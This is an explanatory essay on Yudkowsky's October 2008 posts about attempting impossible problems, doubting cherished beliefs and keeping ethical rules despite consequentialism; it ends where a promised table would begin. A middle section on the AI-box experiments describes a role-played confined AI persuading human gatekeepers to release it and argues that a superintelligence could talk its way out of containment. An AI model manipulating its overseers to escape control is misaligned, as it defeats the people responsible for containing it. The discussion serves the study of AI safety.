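# Yudkowsky's October 2008 Posts on Ethical Injunctions and Attempting the Impossible

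## What Yudkowsky was working on in October 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In October 2008 he published two series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. One is about attempting problems that seem impossible and doubting beliefs you are attached to. In the other, he argued that people who judge acts by their results should still keep fixed moral rules, because their judgment is unreliable. He wrote both while working toward what he called Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity.

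Yudkowsky had turned 29 that September. He worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. The older name refers to a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of problems that humans can, including designing better AI. If people build one, each version could design the next, and the process might quickly lead to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky called this the Singularity, and later the intelligence explosion.

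Overcoming Bias was a group blog about the ways human reasoning goes wrong. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, it began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and added his old posts to it. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists 32 posts under his name for October 2008, though a few are meetup notices or collections of quotations. He published his arguments in near-daily instalments and readers objected in the comments. "Ethics Notes", the last of the ethics posts, consists mostly of his replies to them.

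Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" to mean a property of an AI's whole design, rather than a pleasant manner or a safety feature that engineers could add to a finished machine. In a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September 2008), he wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He saw Friendly AI research as AGI research that rules out most possible designs at the start because their goals would not remain stable. In the post itself, he recalled arguing with a researcher who hoped to build a Friendly AI with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many candidate solutions and breeds from the high scorers. The researcher thought he only needed the right scoring rule, but Yudkowsky talked him out of it.

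The ethics posts rely on a distinction from moral philosophy between consequentialism and deontological rules. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. A deontological rule forbids a kind of act even where the act seems to have better results. For example, a hungry man with no money might be able to steal a loaf of bread from a shop unseen. A consequentialist would weigh the large benefit to the man against the small loss to the shopkeeper and any knock-on effects, such as a habit of stealing, and would consider the theft right if the total favoured it. Someone who holds a deontological rule against theft would leave the loaf alone whatever the total.

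Yudkowsky used the loaf example himself in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (14 October 2008). He described a cautious person who doesn't steal it, even though stealing it really would have done more good than harm, and he called that caution a virtue. He was a consequentialist, but he sided with the rule against stealing because he thought human brains evolved to make self-serving acts seem good for everyone, a flaw he called corrupted hardware.

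### The plan he had given up

In the 1990s, before Yudkowsky took up Friendly AI, he wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and gave no thought to securing its goals. Part of his motive was to save lives. He recalled in *On Doing the Impossible* (6 October 2008) that he had calculated that about 55 million people die each year, or 150,000 a day, and concluded that bringing the Singularity forward by one hour would be a reasonable achievement for a career. At that rate, about 6,250 people die each hour.

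He also had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (19 September 2008), where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". It starts from an admission of ignorance: nobody knows whether life has any meaning. Let *p* be the probability that it has none, in which case every outcome is worth the same. Then the expected advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is

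$$p \times 0 + (1-p) \times [U(\text{build}) - U(\text{don't build})]$$

where *U* is the value of each choice if some outcomes do matter. The meaningless case contributes nothing, so one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans are still arguing about what it is, which suggests that the question is too hard for them, so they need a smarter mind to answer it. Eliezer1997 had a reply ready for anyone who feared that such a mind would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity is in fact the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, and then there is nothing wrong with building the machine either.

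The cancellation is valid, but there is a mistake in the bracket. Eliezer1997 took it for granted that building comes out ahead if anything matters at all. This requires assuming that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would necessarily act on it, which the older Yudkowsky says his younger self "did not even think to explicitly note". Without that assumption, the reply about wiping out humanity leaves out a third possibility, that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway because nothing in its goals refers to right and wrong. The same assumption explains why he had ignored Friendly AI. He had thought it both impossible and useless to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action, so he saw no problem to work on.

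The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI, began as a way of getting to superintelligence sooner. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself. Brian Atkins, who had just sold his web company Hypermart, emailed to ask whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky told him that it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years, and for a while the two considered starting another internet company to pay for the work. A year or two later Yudkowsky decided that a small organisation could start on open-source groundwork such as new programming languages, which led to the institute. By 2008 he called this strategy "entirely wrong".

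By 2001 he had noticed the problem, and he wrote a book-length treatment of it, *Creating Friendly AI*, but noticing it did not make him stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dated the real break to late 2002, when a better understanding of optimization led him to conclude that his 1997 designs would have killed him and everyone else if anyone had run them.

He gave two reasons why it had taken so long. The smaller was that anyone in the AGI field who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once, and people recognised no stage of work between knowing how to build an AGI and settling for narrower programs. (The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in the comments that this stage is ordinarily called theoretical AI research and that many academics do it.) The larger reason was that he had never felt that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who agrees that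 car crashes kill people but still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had argued carefully for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he came to realise that "Nature was allowed to kill me" and that his arguments had no bearing on whether the mistake would be fatal.

He concluded from this that the younger Yudkowsky could only have saved himself by refusing to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe, because a person who does not know the rules cannot estimate how much harm that ignorance will do. He thought people could work with vague ideas while looking for better ones, but should not build a superintelligence on them, even if they were the best ideas anyone had.

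The story is poor evidence that humanity had a narrow escape. It is Yudkowsky's memory of his own thinking six to eleven years earlier, and he warned that he did not trust his reconstruction and could not face rereading the old papers. There was no code, and he said the 1997 proposals would have done something definite only "insofar as they were coherent". The story is better evidence of how reasoning can fail, since the young Yudkowsky meant well, was good at finding flaws in other people's positions, and had an answer to every objection to his own.

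One reader, signing as Cormac, asked how far these failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views. Ben Garfinkel raised a similar point in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), giving evidence that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Garfinkel later wrote that he would either drop or better defend his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. The concern about his track record still applies to the October 2008 posts, in which Yudkowsky was again very sure about a subject on which he had earlier been very sure and wrong.

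Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, had a different objection to the new policy. He doubted that anyone could work out Friendliness without a concrete AGI design. He also expected it to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in arriving sooner with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky replied that you won't see what the problem requires until you stop thinking about your rivals and time pressure. These are good reasons not to launch an unsafe machine, but I think they leave Legg's point unanswered, because one group's restraint does nothing to stop the others.

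In the same thread, Carl Shulman granted that racing can make sense, because cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival might lower the total danger. The problem, he said, is that people use this argument with a bias in their own favour. This is close to Yudkowsky's view in the ethics posts.

### The order of the posts

Yudkowsky finished his autobiographical series on 5 October and began posting about attempting the impossible the next day. The table gives each post's date on GreaterWrong, its sequence in GreaterWrong's *Original Sequences*, and its place in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, MIRI's 2015 book of his posts. Dates are in UTC, so "Protected From Myself" is listed under the 19th because it went up at 00:09, when it was still the 18th in the United States.

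| October 2008 | Post | Original sequence | Part of the 2015 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | On Doing the Impossible | Challenging the Difficult | Y, Challenging the Difficult |
| 7 | Make an Extraordinary Effort | Challenging the Difficult | Y, Challenging the Difficult |
| 8 | Shut up and do the impossible! | Challenging the Difficult | Y, Challenging the Difficult |
| 10 | Crisis of Faith | Letting Go | K, Letting Go |
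| 11 | The Ritual | Letting Go | K, Letting Go |
| 14 | Why Does Power Corrupt? | Ethical Injunctions | None |
| 14 | Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans) | Ethical Injunctions | W, Quantified Humanism |
| 15 | Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies | Ethical Injunctions; Against Rationalization | G, Against Rationalization |
| 19 | Protected From Myself | Ethical Injunctions | None |
| 19 | Ethical Inhibitions | Ethical Injunctions | None |
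| 20 | Ethical Injunctions | Ethical Injunctions | W, Quantified Humanism |
| 21 | Prices or Bindings? | Ethical Injunctions | None |
| 21 | Ethics Notes | Ethical Injunctions | None |

The eight ethics posts make up a complete sequence, but the earlier run comes from the ends of two others. Only the last three of the fifteen posts in "Challenging the Difficult" date from that October. One of them, "Shut up and do the impossible!", draws on role-played contests in which Yudkowsky, as a confined AI, tried to talk a human into releasing him. "Crisis of Faith" and its fictional companion "The Ritual" close "Letting Go", a sequence about giving up beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote them in the same week as the posts on the impossible, and in both groups he calls for more effort than people usually make.

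The 2015 book moved the posts further apart. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) announcement describes six books with around 340 of Yudkowsky's posts. The editor, Rob Bensinger, wrote in his own announcement (2015) that he sorted them into 26 lettered parts because readers had complained that the originals had no standard order. "Crisis of Faith" went into the second book, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. Two of the ethics posts went into *Quantified Humanism*, a part about applying theories of value to ordinary decisions, and they come before the autobiography and *Challenging the Difficult*. Someone who reads the book in order reaches the moral rules before the call to attempt the impossible, the reverse of the order in which Yudkowsky wrote them. The book also omits "Prices or Bindings?", where he asked whether a large enough benefit could justify breaking such a rule.

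The original order makes it easier to see why he needed the rules. If someone thinks everybody will die unless his project succeeds, a simple count of consequences would excuse almost anything he did for it. He could rob a bank to fund the work, lie to people who might stop it, or switch the machine on early because a worse team is close behind. High stakes and careful arguments had already led Yudkowsky to a plan that he came to regard as fatal. He changed the plan but still believed the stakes were as high, and in the first days of October he was urging readers to consider attempting the impossible too, if something important enough was at risk.

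## How to attempt a problem that seems impossible, and how to doubt a belief

Yudkowsky's advice to attempt the impossible depends on a distinction he drew in *On Doing the Impossible* between two senses of the word. Sometimes people mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules a thing out. More often they mean "I can't see any way to do that." Perpetual motion from gears is impossible in the first sense, because anyone who understands gears can prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics would run forever. When Yudkowsky used to call a precise theory of intelligence impossible, he meant only that he had looked for a way to get one and found nothing.

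Someone who looks for a solution and finds none may just not understand the subject yet. Yudkowsky thought that a problem that seems impossible often looks much easier after a year or two of study, provided the person has the ability and avoids dead ends. But people who hear "impossible" don't do the study, so their first impression never changes. Yudkowsky didn't apply this to problems that people understand well and know to be hard, such as building a star from scratch, because there is no confusion to clear up.

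His evidence was that, over his career, each problem in AI had come to look less intimidating to him, although his total workload grew as he took on problems he had earlier written off. This is weak support, because by October 2008 he had neither a precise theory of intelligence nor a design for a Friendly AI. He could only report that the problems felt less hopeless, and he had felt that way before about plans he later rejected. Failing to see a method is different from proving that none exists, with or without his example, but nobody can use that distinction to tell which impossible-looking problems will eventually be solved.

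### Setting out to win

Yudkowsky ranked four levels of effort and used Japanese names for the lower two. *Tsuyoku naritai*, "I want to become stronger", means improving on your last attempt. *Isshokenmei* means making a desperate effort, as if your life were at stake. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (7 October 2008), he pointed out that almost anyone can strain for thirty seconds to lift more weight than usual, but that straining won't lift a truck. Lifting a truck requires doing something nobody taught you, which he called an extraordinary effort. He thought this more dangerous than a desperate effort, because a creative idea that goes wrong could blow up the truck and any number of bystanders, while straining too hard may tear a muscle.

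The next day's post, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (8 October 2008), describes the top level, where only a solution counts as success. Someone who leaves their comfort zone, brainstorms for five minutes, rejects every idea and goes home can still have made the extraordinary effort they promised, but at the top level they have failed.

Yudkowsky had explained this in an earlier post, *Trying to Try*. Someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" wants the switch flipped, while someone who says "I'm going to try to flip that switch" may only want a plan that might flip it, which is much easier to get. If you only want to try to make a million dollars, you can buy a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch and tell yourself you used every available resource.

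One reader objected in a comment on *Trying to Try* that half-hearted trying is often sensible. He had tried being a historian and failed, then tried being a mathematician and succeeded, and he thought it would have been dumb to give up sleep for history. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about such cases. He wrote that most people should stick to the possible and that knowing when to lose hope is an important skill, but he gave no test for when to do so.

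Yudkowsky warned against talking yourself into expecting success. Someone who feels sure of winning may relax, or trust that the universe is fair enough to reward a desperate effort. They may also forget what makes the problem hard and accept a false solution. He told readers to keep the obstacles clearly in mind, partly because a person who can state exactly why something is impossible is often close to solving it.

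People often intend to succeed without expecting to. A goalkeeper facing a penalty knows that most penalties go in, but he still means to stop this one. In research, the intention mainly determines when a person stops, and it doesn't require knowing the odds. Someone who wants a solution has to keep looking after ten bad ideas, when someone who only wants to have tried could stop.

The goalkeeper's dive costs him almost nothing, though, and a hard research problem can take decades. If a solution is worth *V*, the attempt costs *C* and the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth making only when

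$$p \times V > C$$

A researcher can ignore the odds during an afternoon's work, but has to consider them when deciding whether to start and whether to give up. Yudkowsky made the advice harder to follow by adding that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. If this is true of everyone, readers whose odds are low must choose between estimating them honestly and doing their best work. The effect probably varies from person to person, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his own experience.

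In *There Is No Try*, Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, recommended describing yourself as "doing" a thing instead of "trying" to do it, but only when this is honest. That often requires real confidence that you will succeed. By that standard, a researcher who is unlikely to solve a problem can resolve to solve it but shouldn't tell a donor that she will.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a role-playing game. People kept asking him why researchers couldn't build a powerful AI and keep it isolated on one computer. He answered that a mind much smarter than a human would persuade someone to release it. When they insisted that no words could persuade them, he offered to play the AI over a text chat while they played the Gatekeeper, the human who decides whether to let it out.

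Yudkowsky describes on his website the first two games, in which he played the AI. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and would have received $10 for keeping the AI in the box. David McFadzean played that July for $20. Both let the AI out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards. Under these rules, the Gatekeeper must keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the Gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's rules in both games.

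He played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He first checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like "the person I turned into" when he started to lose.

Neither player may reveal the conversation. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent later readers from saying they would have resisted his argument, but the secrecy also means nobody can check what happened. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

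Even so, a few games can refute a claim about every possible conversation, which was their purpose. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky said he wanted to show that people who could not imagine anything persuading them were wrong. He pointed out that the Gatekeeper has to announce the release, so he couldn't have faked a win without the other player's consent. If three Gatekeepers really gave in, a firm resolution made in advance is poor security, and a superintelligence should be at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky.

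The games can't establish how often the AI would get out. The five players weren't a random sample, since the first two had told Yudkowsky that nothing could persuade them and the last three seemed to him merely curious. Even if they had been, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. His two losses don't show that confining an AI is safe, because only a human was trying to escape. People guarding a real AI might also be more careful, since no Gatekeeper in these games risked more than money.

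The games are less convincing as an example of doing the impossible, because Yudkowsky admitted that the task had never seemed impossible to him. His wins therefore show that other people misjudged a problem, which gives some support to his point about the word "impossible". They don't show that his attitude helped him win, and he also made a desperate effort in the games he lost.

### "Friendly AI is impossible"

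In the same post, Yudkowsky told his readers that building a Friendly AI was impossible, and that they shouldn't panic. He meant that nobody could yet see how to do it. He therefore advised being very suspicious of any solution that seems to take only an ordinary effort, such as AI boxes, groups of untrustworthy AIs that would somehow be safe as a whole, and suggestions of the form "Just make an AI that does X".

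The rule is useful for deciding which proposals to read sceptically, but it can't refute one. If "impossible" only means that nobody sees a way, then calling a problem impossible doesn't show that a proposed solution is wrong. Yudkowsky also has to assume that somebody would already have found any easy solution. That assumption is good for perpetual motion, which inventors have chased for centuries, but it was poor for Friendly AI in 2008, when by his own account most AI researchers had not spent even five minutes trying to solve it. His case against the shortcuts therefore has to rest on the specific flaws he said each one had.

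He also declined to say how likely anyone was to succeed, because the chance seemed to him to depend so heavily on his own choices and on unknown factors that any estimate would be unstable. A commenter on *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* replied that Robin Hanson would disagree, and cited Hanson's post "You Are Never Entitled to Your Opinion". Hanson held that a belief should be your best available estimate of how things are, and that "I don't know" is no exception.

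Hanson's position is stronger because Yudkowsky was asking people to fund his work, and a donor comparing it with another charity has to assume something about its chances, even if the honest estimate is a very wide range. Yudkowsky did later give a number. According to Garfinkel, he recalled in 2022 that in earlier years he had put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 50%.

### Staging a crisis of faith

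Anyone who works on one problem for years will become attached to some beliefs about it. Two days after telling readers to do the impossible, Yudkowsky published *Crisis of Faith* (10 October 2008), which describes a planned, all-out effort to doubt a cherished belief. The effort counts only if the person could end up either keeping the belief or abandoning it.

His main example was Robert Aumann, an Orthodox Jew and Nobel laureate who proved that ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot agree to disagree. Yudkowsky, an atheist, assumed that Aumann must have questioned his faith at some point and concluded that he "did not doubt successfully". This takes for granted that there is no God, and Yudkowsky knew nothing about what Aumann had considered. A religious reader could say that Aumann doubted properly and got the right answer. But Yudkowsky's general worry is still reasonable,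 because clever people hold contradictory religions and most of them must be wrong about something important.

Yudkowsky listed five warning signs that a belief will take more than an ordinary effort to doubt. The signs are not evidence against the belief, and he noted that they also apply to Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution. He didn't include a worked example from his own project, so the table applies the signs to one of its assumptions, that a small, privately funded team could solve Friendly AI. In 2008 he tended to plan around such a team, a model he called a "brain in a box in a basement".

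| Warning sign | The small-team belief in October 2008 |
|---|---|
| It has been in your mind for a long time | He had expected great things of a small team since at least 2001 |
| Known arguments and refutations surround it | People told him that corporations or armies would build the first AIs, and he had a reply ready |
| You have sunk costs in it | He had co-founded an institute and refused to spend ten years on degrees and ordinary papers |
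| It has emotional consequences | If it was false, he might be unable to affect whether humanity survived |
| It has become mixed up with your personality | He had spent his adult life working in a team of this kind |

All five apply, so he should set aside some uninterrupted hours, rest the day before and find a quiet place. Then he should clear his mind of the standard arguments. The objection about corporations is a bad place to begin because he already has an answer to it. Yudkowsky advises looking for the thought that hurts most, and imagining what a sceptic would say to the first reply and then to the next.

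One painful question is where the belief came from. Yudkowsky first turned to a small organisation as part of an early strategy, and he later rejected the strategy but kept the small team. *Crisis of Faith* warns that people who no longer trust the source of their ideas should be very suspicious when all of those ideas still turn out to be right.

Another is his forecasting record. Garfinkel quotes his 2001 prediction that his team's AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. No such AI was close by October 2008.

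Before he considers each point, he should also check that he is really curious about the answer. Yudkowsky used a rule from probability theory, conservation of expected evidence. If *H* is the belief and *E* is a piece of evidence he might find, then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Suppose he is 60% confident in the small team and is about to look up whether small groups have solved comparable problems. He thinks a good record and a bad one are equally likely. If a good record would raise his confidence to 70%, a bad one must lower it to 50%. If he expects to be at least 60% confident whatever he finds, he has already decided to keep the belief.

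Finally, he should picture a world in which the belief is false and accept that he would be better off knowing. If a large company or a government is going to build the first AGI in that world, he can still do theoretical work that its engineers could use, or try to influence the people in charge.

An honest attempt to doubt the belief would probably have split it in two. A few people might work out how to give an AI stable, good goals, since small groups do sometimes make theoretical breakthroughs. Whether they could also build the first AGI depends on how much hardware and data that takes. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that he underrated the importance of both. Garfinkel judged in 2022 that Hanson's side fitted the past decade of AI progress better, because huge amounts of computing power and data had been central to that progress.

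### Is the technique worth the trouble?

In April 2009 Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, published *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* on LessWrong. He doubted that formal techniques add much to the reasoning of an intelligent person who already knows some science. In a discussion soon afterwards he applied this to the crisis of faith. He said most smart people already do a simple version of it when they stop and think because the evidence is going against them. He thought Yudkowsky's version was unlikely to make people do this more often, and likely but far from certain to make them reach the right answer more often. He said it would be useful only if it did at least one of these and people then acted on the result, and he gave a medium probability to their acting on it.

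Yudkowsky also worried that people might feel pressure to abandon a correct belief to look rational. This is a serious problem for a method that is supposed to allow either keeping or dropping a belief, especially since its model case is a believer losing his religion.

When he asked readers whether they had used the technique, one reported meeting somebody who had changed his mind about something important and acted on it. The same reader had tried it in a coffee shop, abandoned the most painful topic partway and made modest changes on another. One second-hand success and one unfinished attempt are weak evidence. But Alexander's objection was mainly about practical decisions, such as whether to end a relationship. He granted that people don't change their religious or political views often enough, and the small-team belief is much more like a political view than a decision about a relationship.

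### What he came to believe about the odds

Yudkowsky eventually lost hope of a technical solution in time. In April 2022 he published an essay, now usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of giving powerful AIs goals that are good for people. *Don't Die with Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises his advice as maximising the log odds of survival. On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second change saves humanity in far more of the possible futures. The scale lets people see progress even when the chance of winning is tiny. The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument but calls talk of dying depressing, and prefers to look for "outs", a card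 player's term for the draws that could still win the game.

Yudkowsky kept part of the 2008 advice and still told people not to act as though a long shot would work just because everyone would die otherwise. He thought people who make one such comforting assumption go on to make more, until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist.

The essay prompted Garfinkel to publish criticism of Yudkowsky's forecasting record that he had formed a few years earlier from reading old papers and mailing-list discussions. Besides the 2001 prediction, he cited Yudkowsky's expectation in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. Garfinkel deliberately chose examples that reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and said that a fuller survey would look better. He complained that Yudkowsky, who had written at length about ignoring alignment in his youth, had never publicly taken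 these failed forecasts into account.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, since people who make no bold claims have no bold mistakes to find. He thought readers should take Yudkowsky's general view seriously while correcting for overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still be a poor source of probabilities. Another commenter showed why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing some other extinction matters in only one future in 10,000, so work on engineered pandemics loses nearly all its value. If the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but gives no reason to adopt a probability so close to certainty.

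MIRI changed course along with him. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the institute now put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, and that it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so it allows that people could solve alignment with much more time. In his 2008 terms, Yudkowsky still has no proof that alignment is impossible, but he firmly believes that nobody will solve it before someone builds a superintelligence.

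## Why people who judge by results should keep fixed rules

Would-be helpers kept advising Yudkowsky to lie for his project. Some wanted him to announce that the Singularity was certain to come soon. Occasionally someone suggested telling Christians that the AI would create their heaven, or telling the US government that it would give America permanent dominance. Yudkowsky rejected this advice on the basis of what he called an ethical injunction, a rule against doing something even when you have concluded that it is right. In *Ethical Injunctions* (20 October 2008) and the posts around it, he defended such rules on the grounds that human judgment is biased, that some acts fail in ways nobody foresees, and that other people need to be able to trust you.

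### Corrupted hardware

The argument from bias begins with revolutions. A rebel sincerely believes he would rule better than the tyrant, takes power, and is then corrupted by it himself. Yudkowsky thought this pattern had evolved because ancestors who followed it left more descendants. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he built a general argument on it:

1. Humans run on corrupted hardware, so they are biased in favour of self-serving acts such as seizing power.
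2. Looking inward won't reveal the bias, because a distorted judgment feels like a plain fact about the world.
3. So when taking power seems best for everyone, this is only weak evidence that it is best.
4. People can know in advance which kinds of act the bias favours, so they should rule those acts out.

Yudkowsky worded the rule to forbid cheating to gain power even when it *would* benefit the group. If he had written "even when it seems to benefit the group", would-be rulers could have answered that in their case it really would.

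Philosophers test rules against killing with a runaway train that will hit five people unless you push one person into its path. They stipulate that you know pushing will work and nothing else will. Yudkowsky replied that a human running on corrupted hardware can't know that. He said that killing one to save five would be right in a society of AIs that power didn't corrupt, but he refused to extend this answer to himself. He then admitted that his reply seemed to him a dodge, because people do sometimes face such choices. Every legal system, for example, has an implicit answer to how many innocent people may go to jail so that the guilty do too.

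The reply is also weak because pushing a stranger in front of a train does not benefit the person who pushes. The bias in the first premise favours acts that benefit the actor, so it gives little reason to distrust the judgment that one should push. Yudkowsky tied the rule to the direction of the bias. He imagined minds that overestimate the harm their self-serving acts do to others, and said they would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

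The posts reminded two commenters of R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher who described two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have absorbed. At the critical level, they work out what would have the best results. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only the critical level. He thought that humans, who are short of time and information and biased in their own favor, should mostly follow rules and use critical thinking in calm moments to choose them.

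Friendly AI has the same role in Yudkowsky's account as the archangel has in Hare's. By the definitions in the EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, both men are sophisticated consequentialists, who think people should adopt whichever motives will lead them to do what consequentialism requires. A naive consequentialist thinks people should always be motivated by the requirement itself. Yudkowsky emphasizes the direction of people's errors more than Hare does. He thinks that even someone with plenty of time and information is at risk of error when the conclusion would put that person in charge.

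In "Ethical Inhibitions", Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of why people hesitate to steal even when nobody is watching. He suggested, more tentatively than usual, that our ancestors underestimated the odds of getting caught. Someone who stole when it looked safe usually got away with it, but occasionally there was an unseen witness, and the thief lost more in reputation than the theft had gained. Ancestors who felt too inhibited to give in to the temptation therefore did better. If such plans backfired often enough to hurt selfish thieves, he argued, people who want to help others should be even more reluctant to try them.

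Hanson asked why evolution hadn't just raised people's estimate of getting caught. Yudkowsky answered that mutations produce feelings more easily than knowledge, which is why people fear snakes instead of holding an abstract belief about how dangerous snakes are. This is plausible, but he had no data, and one reader said he had never felt the inhibition. Evolution also produced both the inhibition and the bias it is supposed to correct. If the inhibition evolved to protect a thief's standing in a small band, we can learn little from it about which acts would help strangers today.

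Yudkowsky couldn't think of a king who had lied and murdered his way to power and then ruled well. Scott Alexander offered Augustus and Cyrus, along with the American and Irish revolutions. He added that people remember Mao more easily than revolutionaries who governed quietly, and that they stop seeing an act as a transgression once it succeeds. Yudkowsky conceded that these biases distort the historical record, which leaves his claim that such plans rarely work with little support.

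### Black-swan bets

Phil Goetz, another commenter, complained that Yudkowsky blamed everything on human bias and neglected how unpredictable outcomes are. The argument about black-swan bets addresses that unpredictability. Such bets usually bring a small benefit but occasionally fail disastrously for reasons the chooser did not foresee. If history shows that a kind of act follows this pattern, a favourable calculation is poor evidence that the act is safe, because it leaves out whatever would cause the disaster.

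Yudkowsky later gave the example of someone who overrules an authority and is right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes each do a hundred times as much harm as a success does good. If each success is worth one unit, ten attempts on average gain nine units and lose a hundred. Someone whose first nine attempts all succeeded would think the policy was excellent.

Yudkowsky's strongest case was self-deception. A liar knows the truth and can watch for trouble, but people who have deceived themselves can't guess what harm will follow. He described somebody who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. He accepted that people have often been better off with a false belief, but compared this to a lottery, where some ticket always wins and nobody can know which one to buy. He knew of nobody who had *knowingly* faced a case where self-deception was the better choice. A man hiding Jews in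 his basement may practice believing that nobody is there before the Gestapo officer arrives, but he still knows that he is hiding them.

Another of his examples is much weaker. He claimed that the comforting belief in an afterlife had done more harm than good, because it kept people from freezing the dead for later revival. This assumes that revival would work.

Some readers thought the rule too strict. One suggested that a person abused in childhood might be better off not knowing about it. Another pointed out that successful people often begin with too much optimism. These examples show that false beliefs can help, which Yudkowsky had already granted, but they don't show how anyone could choose one safely.

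"Protected From Myself" gives Yudkowsky's personal evidence. In his early years he told supporters that he didn't know when the Singularity would come and that his plans might fail. When he abandoned those plans, he could explain what had changed his mind and let supporters decide again whether to back him. If he had promised them a Singularity within ten years, he would have had no honest way to explain why he was starting over. He credited his recovery mainly to the simplicity of honesty, since a liar has to remember what he told each group.

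Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be imagining the effect. When a reader asked whether other ethical rules had protected him too, he mentioned avoiding things that would have complicated his life later, but said he didn't know whether his reluctance to take power had helped. This is one man's account of his own past, and it supports honesty much better than it supports fixed rules in general.

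### Promises without exceptions

"Prices or Bindings?" contrasts two kinds of rule. A rule is a price if a large enough benefit justifies breaking it, and a binding if no benefit does. Yudkowsky gives the example of a serial killer who confesses to a priest that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. He thinks the priest shouldn't turn the killer in. The killer comes only because the Catholic Church would condemn any priest who broke the seal of the confessional for any reason. Without that assurance he would stay away, and the priest would have no chance to talk him out of more killing.

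Yudkowsky compared the case of a killer confessing to a priest with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The killer cooperates by confessing, and the priest by keeping silent. Once the killer has confessed, the priest might save lives by calling the police, but killers who can predict this won't confess. Yudkowsky did not think it obvious that the priest's secular equivalent should break a confidence, even to stop a visitor who planned to wipe out humanity with a home-made germ.

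Raising the stakes doesn't weaken this argument. If people know that you would lie to save the world, they have no reason to believe you when the world is at stake. But the argument works only if others can tell whether you would keep your word. Yudkowsky suggested that brain scans might one day help them tell. The argument also covers only rules that other people rely on when they deal with you, so it gives a thief nobody suspects little reason not to steal.

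The priest's silence must also do more good than reporting would, and Yudkowsky had no figures on how many killers change their minds after confessing. One reader noted that the law requires psychiatrists to report a patient who credibly threatens to kill someone. People still see psychiatrists, so a promise of confidentiality with a known exception can keep much of its value.

### Redoing the calculation

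Yudkowsky warned against redoing the calculation to allow for corrupted hardware and black-swan bets, then robbing the bank if that still came out ahead. He expected readers to propose this, but he thought the second calculation might be as corrupt as the first.

Invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose people are tempted to break a serious rule 100,000 times, and breaking it is right in 1 case in 1,000. They approve 95% of the right acts and 5% of the wrong ones. The last column shows how many times larger the gain from a right act must be than the harm from a wrong one for acting on their judgment to be worthwhile.

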